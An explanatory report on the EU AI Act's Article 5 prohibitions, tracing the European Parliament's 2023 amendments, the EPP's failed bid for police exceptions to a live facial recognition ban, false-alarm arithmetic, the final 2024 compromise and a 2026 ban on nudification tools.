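# The European Parliament and the AI Act's bans on biometric surveillance and other practices

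## What the AI Act bans and what Parliament added to the list

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it sets conditions under which companies and public bodies may sell and use AI systems, but Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. The European Commission proposed four bans in April 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a much longer and stricter list. The 2024 law contained eight bans, more than the Commission had proposed but fewer and less strict than Parliament wanted. A ninth, on AI tools that undress people in photographs or produce child abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

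Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, can each amend it, and it becomes law only when both accept the same text. They usually reach agreement in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that include the Commission. Parliament's vote of June 2023 set its negotiating position, which the governments could reject. The largest political group in the Parliament is the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

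The Act ranks AI systems in four levels of risk, with the practices banned by Article 5 at the top and "high-risk" systems one level down. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives software that sorts CVs and software that scores exams as examples of high-risk systems. A company may sell such a system if it meets requirements on matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight, but meeting those requirements does not make a banned practice legal. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within eight fixed areas, whereas any change to Article 5 takes new legislation, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). A practice that was dropped from Parliament's list of bans during the negotiations could still be regulated. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition (inferring feelings or intentions from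 a face, a voice or a pulse) at work and in schools, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

Several of the bans depend on what a system does with a face. Verification compares a face with a single stored one, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification compares a face with a whole database to find out whose it is. The European Parliament (2024) described this difference in its amendments as one-to-one versus one-to-many comparison, and excluded verification from its definition of remote identification. Identification is remote when it happens at a distance and the operator does not know beforehand whether the person will be there. The Act calls it "real-time" if the result comes without significant delay and "post" if someone runs recorded footage through the system later. A camera system that sorts passers-by by apparent ethnicity is carrying out biometric categorisation, even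 if it never identifies any of them.

### From four bans to Parliament's list

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned AI that manipulates people subliminally in harmful ways or exploits the vulnerabilities of children and disabled people. It would also have banned social scoring by public authorities. Police could not have used live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly needed it to look for victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes.

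Parliament's Amendments 215 to 228, adopted on 14 June 2023, rewrote that list.

| Amendment | Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 | Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm | Adds deliberate manipulation and deception; any "significant harm" counts; exception for approved therapy with consent |
| 216 | Exploiting vulnerability | Covers age and physical or mental disability | Adds personality traits and social or economic situation |
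| 217 | Biometric categorisation | No ban | New ban on sorting people by sensitive or protected attributes; exception for approved therapy with consent |
| 218–219 | Social scoring | Binds public authorities and those acting for them | Binds everyone; also covers the scoring of groups |
| 220–223 | Live identification in public spaces | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, with no exceptions |
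| 224 | Predictive policing | No ban | New ban on using profiling, location or past offences to predict offending |
| 225 | Scraping of facial images | No ban | New ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping |
| 226 | Emotion recognition | No ban | New ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education |
| 227 | Retrospective identification in public spaces | No ban | New ban, except with judicial authorisation in a targeted search over a serious crime already committed |
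| 228 | Other EU law | No provision | Not a ban: prohibitions in data protection, discrimination, consumer and competition law stay in force |

Parliament widened three of the Commission's bans, made the fourth absolute and added five new ones. The contested bans were those on biometric categorisation, predictive policing, emotion recognition and both forms of remote identification, most of which affected police work. The other four changed less in the negotiations.

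### Manipulation, vulnerability, social scoring and scraping

It is hard to think of a product that the Commission's narrow ban on manipulation would have covered. The ban applied only to systems that worked on people below the level of consciousness and did them physical or psychological harm. Parliament added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which people may notice, and let either a system's objective or its effect bring it under the ban. The final law keeps nearly all of this. It bans a system only if it uses a prohibited technique that appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to do so (Parliament had written "likely"). The exception for therapy moved from the article to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the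 start of an EU law.

The phrase "significant harm" sets a threshold that the Commission's draft lacked, but it also allows the ban to cover financial loss. The clearest example is a scam in which a cloned voice or face impersonates a family member. In its 2026 report, the European Commission accepted that AI systems intended for such fraud may fall under the ban if the loss is significant and there is a plausible causal link between the system and the loss. How large the loss must be is still undecided, and the Commission is waiting to see how the member states interpret it.

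The Commission's proposed ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covered age and disability. Parliament added a person's "social or economic situation" and "known or predicted personality traits". The final law covers age, disability and "a specific social or economic situation", but not personality traits. That is a loss for Parliament, because much commercial profiling tries to predict who is impulsive or anxious. A gambling app that singled out people deep in debt could breach this ban, but one that singled out impulsive people would have to fall under the manipulation ban instead. The Commission's own example is chatbots that offer companionship or mental support, and it thinks the two bans may already cover the most harmful of them.

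The Commission's 2021 draft banned social scoring only when it was done by or for public authorities. Parliament removed that limit, and the final law kept the change. The ban therefore also covers private firms, such as one that scores people on their social media posts and sells the scores to landlords. It applies to scores that are based on social behaviour or personal characteristics over a period of time and that lead to bad treatment. That treatment must either occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or be out of proportion to what the person did. Parliament also proposed a separate definition of social scoring that mentioned socio-economic status, but the final text left it out. Ordinary credit scoring stays on the high-risk list.

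The ban on scraping is the one new entry that Parliament got almost word for word. It covers AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. The final text adds only that the ban on putting such a system into service applies when this is done "for this specific purpose". The standard example is Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs on the open web. Because the ban covers only untargeted scraping, it does not apply to an investigator who gathers pictures of one wanted person. It also covers only the building of databases, while the rules on identification govern whether police may search for a face in an existing one.

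### Dates, fines and enforcement

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but hardly anyone could enforce them for the first eighteen months. The chapter on penalties applied from 2 August 2025 and enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. In May 2026 the Commission was still reporting that member states had not finished designating their authorities. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities and the Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August.

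The maximum fine for a breach of Article 5 is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that turns over 10 billion euros a year could be fined up to 700 million, and a small firm that turns over 10 million could be fined up to 700,000. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, even though several of the bans are aimed at the police.

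The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as "highly fragmented and decentralized". Each country has its own market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act much as they would enforce product safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and added the ninth ban, gives part of this work to the AI Office, a body inside the Commission. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. It can inspect business premises, order access to a system and impose the same fines, and it must publish its decisions. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. National authorities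 normally still supervise employers that use emotion recognition on staff and police forces that run camera networks.

No authority appears to have issued a fine or a formal decision under Article 5 by early December 2026. This is hard to confirm because authorities in 27 countries can act separately, and a small national ruling might attract little notice. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in mid-October, was about incidents at AI laboratories, which suggests that no earlier Article 5 case had drawn wide attention. Four months of enforcement is also very little time to open a case, hear the company and decide.

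Without rulings, the main aid to interpretation is the guidelines the Commission published on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They explain the prohibitions and give practical examples, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what Article 5 means. The Commission had approved the guidelines but not yet formally adopted them when it published them, according to LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*.

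### The ban on nudifiers and AI-made child abuse material

The Commission must review the list of bans every year. For the first review, the AI Office consulted the member states in May 2025. Most of those present saw no need to amend Article 5, mainly because nobody had any experience with it yet. A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, and slightly more than a tenth of them proposed further bans.

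The Commission also reviewed 3,791 AI incidents logged between January 2024 and May 2025 by a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor draws mostly on media reports from around the world, so it shows what kinds of harm occur better than how common they are in Europe. Sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors, had no clear place in Article 5. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability do not cover the tools that make these deepfakes, because the tools do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

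By the time that report came out on 20 May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and Council had already agreed to ban "nudification". The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package agreed on 7 May that mostly simplifies the Act and postpones its high-risk rules. It followed the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which users had got to undress real people in photographs. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

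The abstentions are weak evidence of how members viewed the ban. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the conservative ECR group abstained because it wanted more simplification. The Greens and The Left welcomed the ban but objected to reopening the Act at all. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 167 of the 168 EPP members who took part voted in favour, while most of The Left voted against the package, which included the ban.

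The amending regulation adds two points to Article 5. One covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Altering an existing intimate picture counts only if the change exposes more of the body or alters the sexual activity, so adjusting the brightness does not count. The other point covers child sexual abuse material as a 2011 EU directive defines it. This point does not require an identifiable person or mention consent. It allows for defences under national law, for example for police investigating such crimes and for testers checking whether a system can produce the material.

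Makers and users face different tests. A maker breaches the ban by marketing a system intended to produce such material. It also breaches the ban if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get the material out of the system without significant technical modification, and the maker has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against this. This second test is unusual for Article 5 because it can make an ordinary image generator a prohibited product if it lacks filters. A user breaches the ban only by setting out to make the material. The rule on use binds "deployers", which in the Act excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. If a teenager at home uses a tool to undress a classmate in a photograph, the AI Act therefore applies to the company that supplied the tool, but the teenager's conduct is a matter for criminal law.

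In April, before the deal, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported a ban that would spare legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). The regulation partly meets this request by leaving room for medical imaging and virtual try-on apps. It is much less definite about what counts as an adequate safeguard. Its recitals mention filters, refusal training and abuse detection, and call for state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably reduce the likelihood of prohibited output. The February 2025 guidelines do not clarify this because, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes, they do not cover the new bans.

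## The EPP amendment on live facial recognition and why it failed

The Parliament was already divided over police use of AI in October 2021, when it adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), was responsible for the text. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported that Parliament rejected amendments proposed by some EPP members. The resolution was not legally binding, but the AI Act would be. The EPP fought the Act's ban on live facial recognition twice, in committee in May 2023 and before the full Parliament in June.

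### The committee deal of May 2023

The internal market and civil liberties committees handled the AI Act together, with Brando Benifei, an Italian from S&D, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe, as co-rapporteurs. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reports that the committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, but the European Parliament's official *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour. They include 26 of the 29 EPP members who voted, among them Geoffroy Didier and Jeroen Lenaers, who would argue for the EPP's exceptions a month later.

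The EPP had opposed the ban on biometric identification in a separate vote that day and lost. Reports of the result conflict. Agence Europe gives 58 votes for the ban, 10 against and 36 abstentions, whereas Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* gives 57:36:10, which would mean 36 against and 10 abstentions. The second version is more plausible, because a group that opposed the ban had little reason for so many of its members to abstain. The official sheet doesn't resolve the conflict because it covers only the final vote.

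The committees' text allowed police to use retrospective identification if a judge agreed. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* says the EPP had obtained this permission in the negotiations, so the group's new amendments in June came as a surprise. Benifei accused the EPP of going back on a deal. "It's better to respect pacts," he said after the vote. "Otherwise, you lose face."

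### What the EPP proposed

The EPP tabled three amendments on live identification. Their wording appears in the Polish edition of the European Parliament's official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 14 czerwca 2023 r* (2024).

Amendment 802 would have replaced the complete ban with one that applied only to law enforcement and had three exceptions. Police could have used live identification where strictly necessary to search for missing people, including children, to prevent a terrorist attack, or to find the perpetrator or suspect of certain crimes. Those crimes had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years and appear on the list in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant. The amendment did not require that the person be wanted under such a warrant, although some news reports described the exception that way.

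Amendment 801 was a fallback that would have left the ban in place but added a new article allowing member states to depart from it for similar purposes, with prior authorisation. Its exception for crime was broader than Amendment 802's because it dropped the list and kept only the three-year threshold, which covers ordinary theft in Germany and France.

Amendment 800, a recital, set out the reasoning that in extraordinary circumstances the risks of live identification could be "outweighed by the substantial benefits to society", and mentioned children's safety in particular, as Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*.

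### The votes of 14 June

The minutes record these results, here in the order of the articles, with the recital and the whole text last:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on live identification (220–223) | 335 | 235 | 49 | Adopted |
| EPP's ban with three exceptions (802) | – | – | – | Lapsed without a vote |
| Ban on retrospective identification, with the exception for police (227) | 397 | 193 | 30 | Adopted |
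| Ban on automated behavioural surveillance (776 and 790) | 277 | 306 | 38 | Rejected |
| EPP's separate article: missing people (801, first part) | 268 | 300 | 48 | Rejected |
| EPP's separate article: terrorism and serious crime (801, other parts) | – | – | – | Lapsed without a vote |
| EPP's recital (800) | 233 | 327 | 59 | Rejected |
| The whole text | 499 | 28 | 93 | Adopted |

Amendment 802 lapsed once Parliament had adopted the complete ban, because it was a rival version of the same paragraph. The EPP had asked for a vote in parts on Amendment 801, so members voted first on the part about missing people, which also contained the opening words allowing member states to use the technology. When members rejected that part, the exceptions for terrorism and serious crime lacked the wording they depended on, so Parliament never voted separately on either. The only exception it voted on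 was the one with the most public sympathy, and The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) was right to present the choice as one about missing children.

The exception would have passed if 17 of the members who voted against it had switched sides. That vote was much closer than the vote on the ban, with the EPP's side gaining 33 votes and its opponents losing 35, so some members who wanted a general ban were evidently uneasy about applying it to a search for a child.

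*European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), by the campaign network EDRi (European Digital Rights), gives different numbers, with majorities in the biometric votes ranging from 38 to 94. The larger figure matches the vote on the EPP's recital, 327 to 233, but the majority was 100 for the ban on live identification and 204 for the ban on retrospective identification. No biometric vote in the minutes had a margin of 38, but 38 members abstained in the vote on behavioural surveillance, so EDRi may have mixed up the columns.

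The EPP's amendments failed mainly because the group held only about a quarter of the seats, and S&D, Renew Europe, the Greens and The Left kept to the committee deal and opposed them. EDRi, citing press reports, attributes the attempt to the EPP wanting to appeal to conservative voters in the 2024 European elections. Didier's speech fits that reading, because he warned the other groups that they would have to explain themselves to the public. Benifei said that a very large majority of the EPP supported the whole text despite the defeat, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

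An attempt to make the bans stricter came even closer to passing. The Left and a group of other members proposed banning automated behavioural surveillance, meaning software that monitors people in public and flags conduct it classes as abnormal. A ban on identification does not cover such software, because it need not compare anyone with a database. The proposal was prompted by a French law allowing this surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics, which the French parliament had backed in March. The law's supporters said the cameras would detect abandoned packages and dangerous crowding without scanning faces, though The Irish Times noted that they would pick up gait and gestures. The amendment lost by 29 votes (EDRi says 27) and would have passed if 15 members had switched sides.

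### Whether live facial recognition finds people

The EPP based its case on the belief that the technology works. Didier told the Parliament that the other groups were refusing to use AI to "protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism", and accused them of putting ideology before safety. AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation concerned with missing children, expanded on the argument about children in an open letter to members. It wrote that more than 250,000 children are reported missing in the EU each year, and that 76% of abducted children who were found murdered had been killed within three hours. A search of recorded footage could easily come too late to save these children.

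The second figure is strong evidence that speed matters, but it describes a far smaller group than the first. The letter also mentions no child found by live facial recognition. In the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Benifei answered that these cameras have proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error but no proven benefit for public safety. Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, said that live biometric surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack. EDRi called the EPP's safety claims "vague and un-evidenced".

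The lack of proof that the technology works does not show that it fails. Breyer's point about terrorism has little bearing on missing children, and the same is true of Vitanov's warning in the debate that "those who want to hide will succeed" while innocent people suffer. Terrorists can wear masks and caps, whereas lost children usually have no wish to hide, although an abductor may hide them. Both objections therefore weigh more heavily against the exceptions for terrorism and crime than against the one Parliament voted on.

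### How many alerts would be wrong

Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) puts the false alarm rate "as high as 99%". That figure and claims that facial recognition makes very few mistakes can both be true of the same system, because they measure different things.

Suppose that cameras at a large railway station scan 100,000 people in a day, five of whom are on a police list. The system detects 90% of the listed people it sees and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On average, it will correctly flag 4.5 people (0.9 × 5) and wrongly flag about 100 (0.001 × 99,995). About 96% of its alerts will therefore be wrong, despite the low false-alarm rate, because people who are not on the list far outnumber those who are.

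If *N* people walk past a system with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, and *W* of them are on the list, the share of alerts that are correct is *Wd* / (*Wd* + (*N* − *W*)*f*). The table shows this share for two false alarm rates, and for a day when only one listed person passes.

| False alarm rate | Listed people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
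|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

Breyer's figure is plausible as a share of alerts, and even a good system could produce it. A false alarm rate ten times lower would help a great deal, but most alerts would still point to the wrong person. These rates are assumptions for the calculation. Real rates depend on the software, the cameras, the light and the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be before the system raises an alert. A stricter threshold cuts false alarms but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

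False alarms also depend on the length of the list, which partly supports the EPP's case. Every face is compared with every entry, so a longer list gives more chances for a mistake. If the chance of wrongly matching one passer-by with one entry is 1 in 10 million, a list of 10,000 suspects would trigger false alarms for about 0.1% of passers-by, and a list of 1,000 for about 0.01%. A search for a single missing child would produce about one false alarm for every 10 million people scanned. The accuracy objection is therefore strong against a general search for suspects but weak against a search for one child, unless the system is much worse at recognising children.

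Benifei told Parliament that the technology is less accurate for women, children and people who are not white, but he gave no figures. An average can hide such differences. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 people at the station belong to a minority for whom the false alarm rate is 0.3%, while the rate for the other 80,000 is 0.05%. The overall rate is still 0.1%, or 100 false alarms, but 60 of them fall on the minority, whose members are each six times as likely as anyone else to be flagged by mistake.

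How much a false alarm matters depends on what the police do next. If an officer compares two photographs and sees the mistake, the passer-by is not noticeably affected, but an officer who stops and questions people would do so about 100 times a day in the first example. Many people would accept that to save a kidnapped child, but far fewer would accept it to catch someone suspected of theft.

### Whether the exceptions can stay narrow

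Lenaers called the Commission's original proposal "very balanced" and said the EPP's amendments would allow AI only "in very targeted situations". Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported that, after the vote, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, still favoured live use in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children.

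EDRi replied that the Commission's exceptions only looked narrow. They covered crimes such as smuggling exotic plants, because the Commission had relied on the same arrest warrant list that the EPP then used in Amendment 802. EDRi also cited the EU's data protection supervisor, who had pointed out that police routinely use terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance. Patrick Breyer added that governments treat such exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws.

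AMBER Alert Europe's own figures support this objection. A quarter of a million reports a year is one every two minutes, or about 25 a day in the average member state. Amendment 801 did not require the missing person to be in danger, and it set no limit on how long the cameras could run or how large an area they could cover. Its condition that the use be strictly necessary would have excluded many cases, but each government would have decided which. The foundation suggested linking the exception to an assessment of the risk to life. An amendment with that condition would have been harder to attack, and only 17 members needed to change their minds for it to pass.

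No redrafting could meet one part of the objection. Breyer argued that, however narrow the purpose of a search, the system has to scan everyone who passes to find even one person, "which is exactly what mass surveillance is". Better accuracy would not help, since a perfect system would still scan all 100,000 people at the station to find five. Tudorache took much the same position in the debate when he said that Europe did not want mass surveillance and that this was "what China does, not us". The underlying disagreement is over whether a scan harms someone whom the system does not match and whose data it deletes at once. Supporters of the exceptions see little harm in it, while Breyer thinks that people who feel constantly watched stop standing up for their rights.

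### Whether prior authorisation is enough

Both sides already trusted judges to some degree. Tudorache defended Parliament's text as balanced because it let police use biometric identification, but only on recorded footage, after a serious crime and with a court's explicit permission. The EPP could fairly ask why a judge who could authorise that should not also be able to authorise live identification.

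One answer is that retrospective searches can be limited to cases involving a serious crime, while a live search has to run before anyone knows whether the person will appear. But Parliament's text allowed neither kind of search for a missing person, such as a child, when nothing yet pointed to a crime. EDRi took the more consistent position that retrospective identification can do as much harm as live identification, and it was disappointed that Parliament had not banned both.

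Amendment 801 was also weaker on this point than the committee deal, because it required prior authorisation but not specifically from a judge. Even a judge would have decided each case separately, without control over how many searches were running in a city at once. Breyer noted that there are always many people wanted under judicial warrants, so police would almost always have a lawful reason to keep the cameras on.

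Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member from the Greens/EFA group, was more worried about who might control the cameras later. He asked members to imagine the worst politician in their own country and consider whether they would want that person to have "a remote control to such spying". The cameras may well outlast the government that installed them, and requiring authorisation protects people only while the courts or officials who grant it stay independent.

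## Facial recognition in the final law and in national practice

Parliament held out for a complete ban on live identification until 8 December 2023, when its negotiators accepted three exceptions. These closely resemble the exceptions that the EPP had failed to get through Parliament in June, but have stricter conditions.

### How the trilogue ended the complete ban

The governments had agreed in December 2022 on a Council position that would have given the police more freedom than the Commission had proposed. They dropped the word "imminent" from the Commission's exception for threats to life or physical safety, and added threats to health and critical infrastructure.

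On 17 October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, outlined a bargain in a note to the other governments (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Parliament would accept exceptions for live identification and give up some of its new bans. In return, the governments would narrow the exceptions, cut the list of crimes from 32 to 16 and consider extra safeguards. In November, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that Parliament was seriously considering such an exchange.

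The last round began on 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators had a provisional agreement on the large models behind chatbots, but none on policing. Eunews reported that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position on policing almost in full. Benifei had said as the talks began that he could accept exceptions if there was independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that on 8 December the two sides were still working on safeguards for police use. They reached a deal just before midnight.

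Parliament gave up the complete ban and, with it, the ban on retrospective identification. It got narrower exceptions than the governments had wanted, outside approval for live searches, and a mandatory assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. It also kept several of its other new bans, some in reduced form. Its negotiators had little leverage, because without a deal there would have been no AI Act and so no specific EU ban on live identification.

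Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows 153 EPP members in favour and one against, while 21 of the 29 members of The Left who took part voted against. Members voted on the whole Act, so the result is a poor measure of support for the exceptions.

### When the police may search live

The final law allows the police to use live identification in publicly accessible spaces only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes.

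| Purpose | Commission, 2021 | EPP's Amendment 802, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims and missing people | Potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Missing people, including children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; any missing person |
| Preventing attacks | Imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack | Terrorist attack | Imminent threat to life or physical safety; "genuine and present" or "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist threat |
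| Finding suspects | 32 types of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The same | 16 types of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The final law therefore includes exceptions for all three purposes the EPP had sought. The exception for missing people is as broad as the one Parliament rejected in June, and it still does not require the person to be in danger. The exception for attacks is broader than the one in Amendment 802, because it also covers threats to life unrelated to terrorism. Only the exception for suspects became clearly narrower.

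The sentence threshold is based on the maximum sentence "in the Member State concerned", according to the rule as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The same offence may therefore justify a live search in one country but not in another.

The list of offences also changed after October. Springlex's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* (2024) gives the final version, which ranges from terrorism and murder to drug trafficking and hijacking. It drops arson and racism from Spain's draft and adds environmental crime. EDRi had complained that the Commission's exceptions covered the smuggling of exotic plants, and the exceptions may still cover it in countries that punish it severely enough.

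A live search must also meet a series of procedural conditions:

1. The country must have passed a law that allows such searches and sets detailed rules for them. It can allow all three purposes, some of them or none, and it must notify the Commission of the law within 30 days of adopting it.
2. The police must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public part of an EU database. In an emergency they can start before registering it.
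3. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. It has to check that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, area and the people sought.
4. In an urgent case the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
5. The police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. These authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes aggregate figures.

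If a child were abducted from a railway station at six in the evening, police in a country with the necessary law could start scanning faces at once and would have until six the next evening to request approval. This procedure greatly weakens the claim that prior approval would make the technology useless in an emergency. But a short search can end before anyone outside the police has examined it.

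The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", so they cannot scan a crowd to find out who is there. An article on the law site Verfassungsblog calls "targeted" inherently vague and warns that it could cover people who are not formally suspects. This is unavoidable in searches for missing people, but it could matter a great deal in preventing terrorism, where the police may be interested in someone who has not committed an offence.

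Two safeguards are weaker in the final law than in Spain's October note. The note suggested that only a judge should be able to approve a live search, but the final law also lets an independent administrative authority do so. The note also suggested reporting the size of each watch list, the estimated number of people scanned and the error rate. The final article requires only the number of decisions on requests and their results. The annual reports may therefore reveal little about how often the cameras flag the wrong person, which was one of the main disputes in Parliament.

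### Shops, stadiums and national security

The Commission's draft banned live identification only "for the purposes of law enforcement". Parliament struck out those words, so its ban would also have applied to a supermarket looking for known shoplifters or a football club looking for banned fans. The final law restored the words. Its ban covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf, so it applies to a stadium operator that scans the crowd at the request of the police, but not to one that does so for its own purposes.

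Data protection law governs the private uses. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A shop can hardly get explicit consent from everyone who walks past its cameras, so live identification there will often be illegal anyway. But the shop can argue that an exception applies, which it could not have done under Parliament's ban. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out that a member state can extend the Act's ban to private companies.

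A place can be publicly accessible even if it is privately owned or charges for entry, so stadiums and shopping centres count, though border control areas and prisons do not. Some cases are less clear, and Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues (2024), a group of members of Parliament, asked the Commission how the rule applied to places such as the area around a school.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The Council had insisted on such an exclusion. *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, by the digital rights group Access Now, warned that governments could use it to exempt any activity they consider relevant to national security. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat, because a camera network that the police also use against ordinary crime remains subject to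 the Act. But outsiders will struggle to check how a secret service uses its own system.

Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU cooperation in policing and criminal justice, which extend to police rules made under the EU treaties' data protection article. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the ban on live identification by the police rests on that article, whereas most of the other bans rest on the article about the single market. According to the recitals in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Denmark is not bound by the rules on live and retrospective identification by the police. Ireland is exempt only where it has not joined the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation.

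### Recorded footage

Parliament wanted to ban retrospective identification in public spaces unless a judge authorised a targeted search over a serious crime. The Commission and the Council wanted to treat it as high-risk, and they largely won. Article 26(10) of the final law requires police who use retrospective identification to search for a particular suspect or convicted person to request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The authorisation can come from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review.

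The law makes a large exception for the initial identification of a potential suspect, which the police can carry out without authorisation if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop camera films an unknown thief, officers can compare the picture with their database without authorisation, but they need it to then trace the identified person through footage from across the city. Spain had proposed much the same division in October.

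The final law also dropped the requirement that the crime be serious. Parliament's press release on the December deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described retrospective identification as limited to people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but Article 26(10) refers only to "a criminal offence". The article does forbid untargeted use with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a missing person.

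These conditions for searching recorded footage do not apply yet because they belong to the high-risk rules, which the 2026 amending regulation postponed to December 2027. Until then, the rules for a police search depend on whether it counts as live. Live searches are already banned unless they meet all the conditions for live use described above, while searches of recorded footage are subject to national law and the EU's data protection rules for the police.

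The Act counts a search as live unless it follows a significant delay, so that the police cannot evade the ban by waiting a moment, but it does not say how many minutes count as significant. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) suggest that a delay is significant at least once the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them.

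If the police film a banned march and run the faces through a database ten minutes later, while most of the marchers are still there, this is a live search under the guidelines. Taking part in a banned march is not on the list of offences, so the search is illegal unless another exception applies. If the police run the same footage that evening, after everyone has gone home, the search is retrospective and the ban does not apply, even though the marchers face the same fine. The distinction makes sense if the main danger is that officers can follow or stop people on the spot, but it does little for someone who stays away from a protest for fear of being identified at all.

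### Whether the exceptions amount to a guide

After the December deal, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, called the result "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied that it was "a guidebook on how to use" a technology that has no place in a democracy. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) said that the EU had taken its first steps to legalise live facial recognition across the bloc, but accepted that the conditions were narrower than the governments had wanted.

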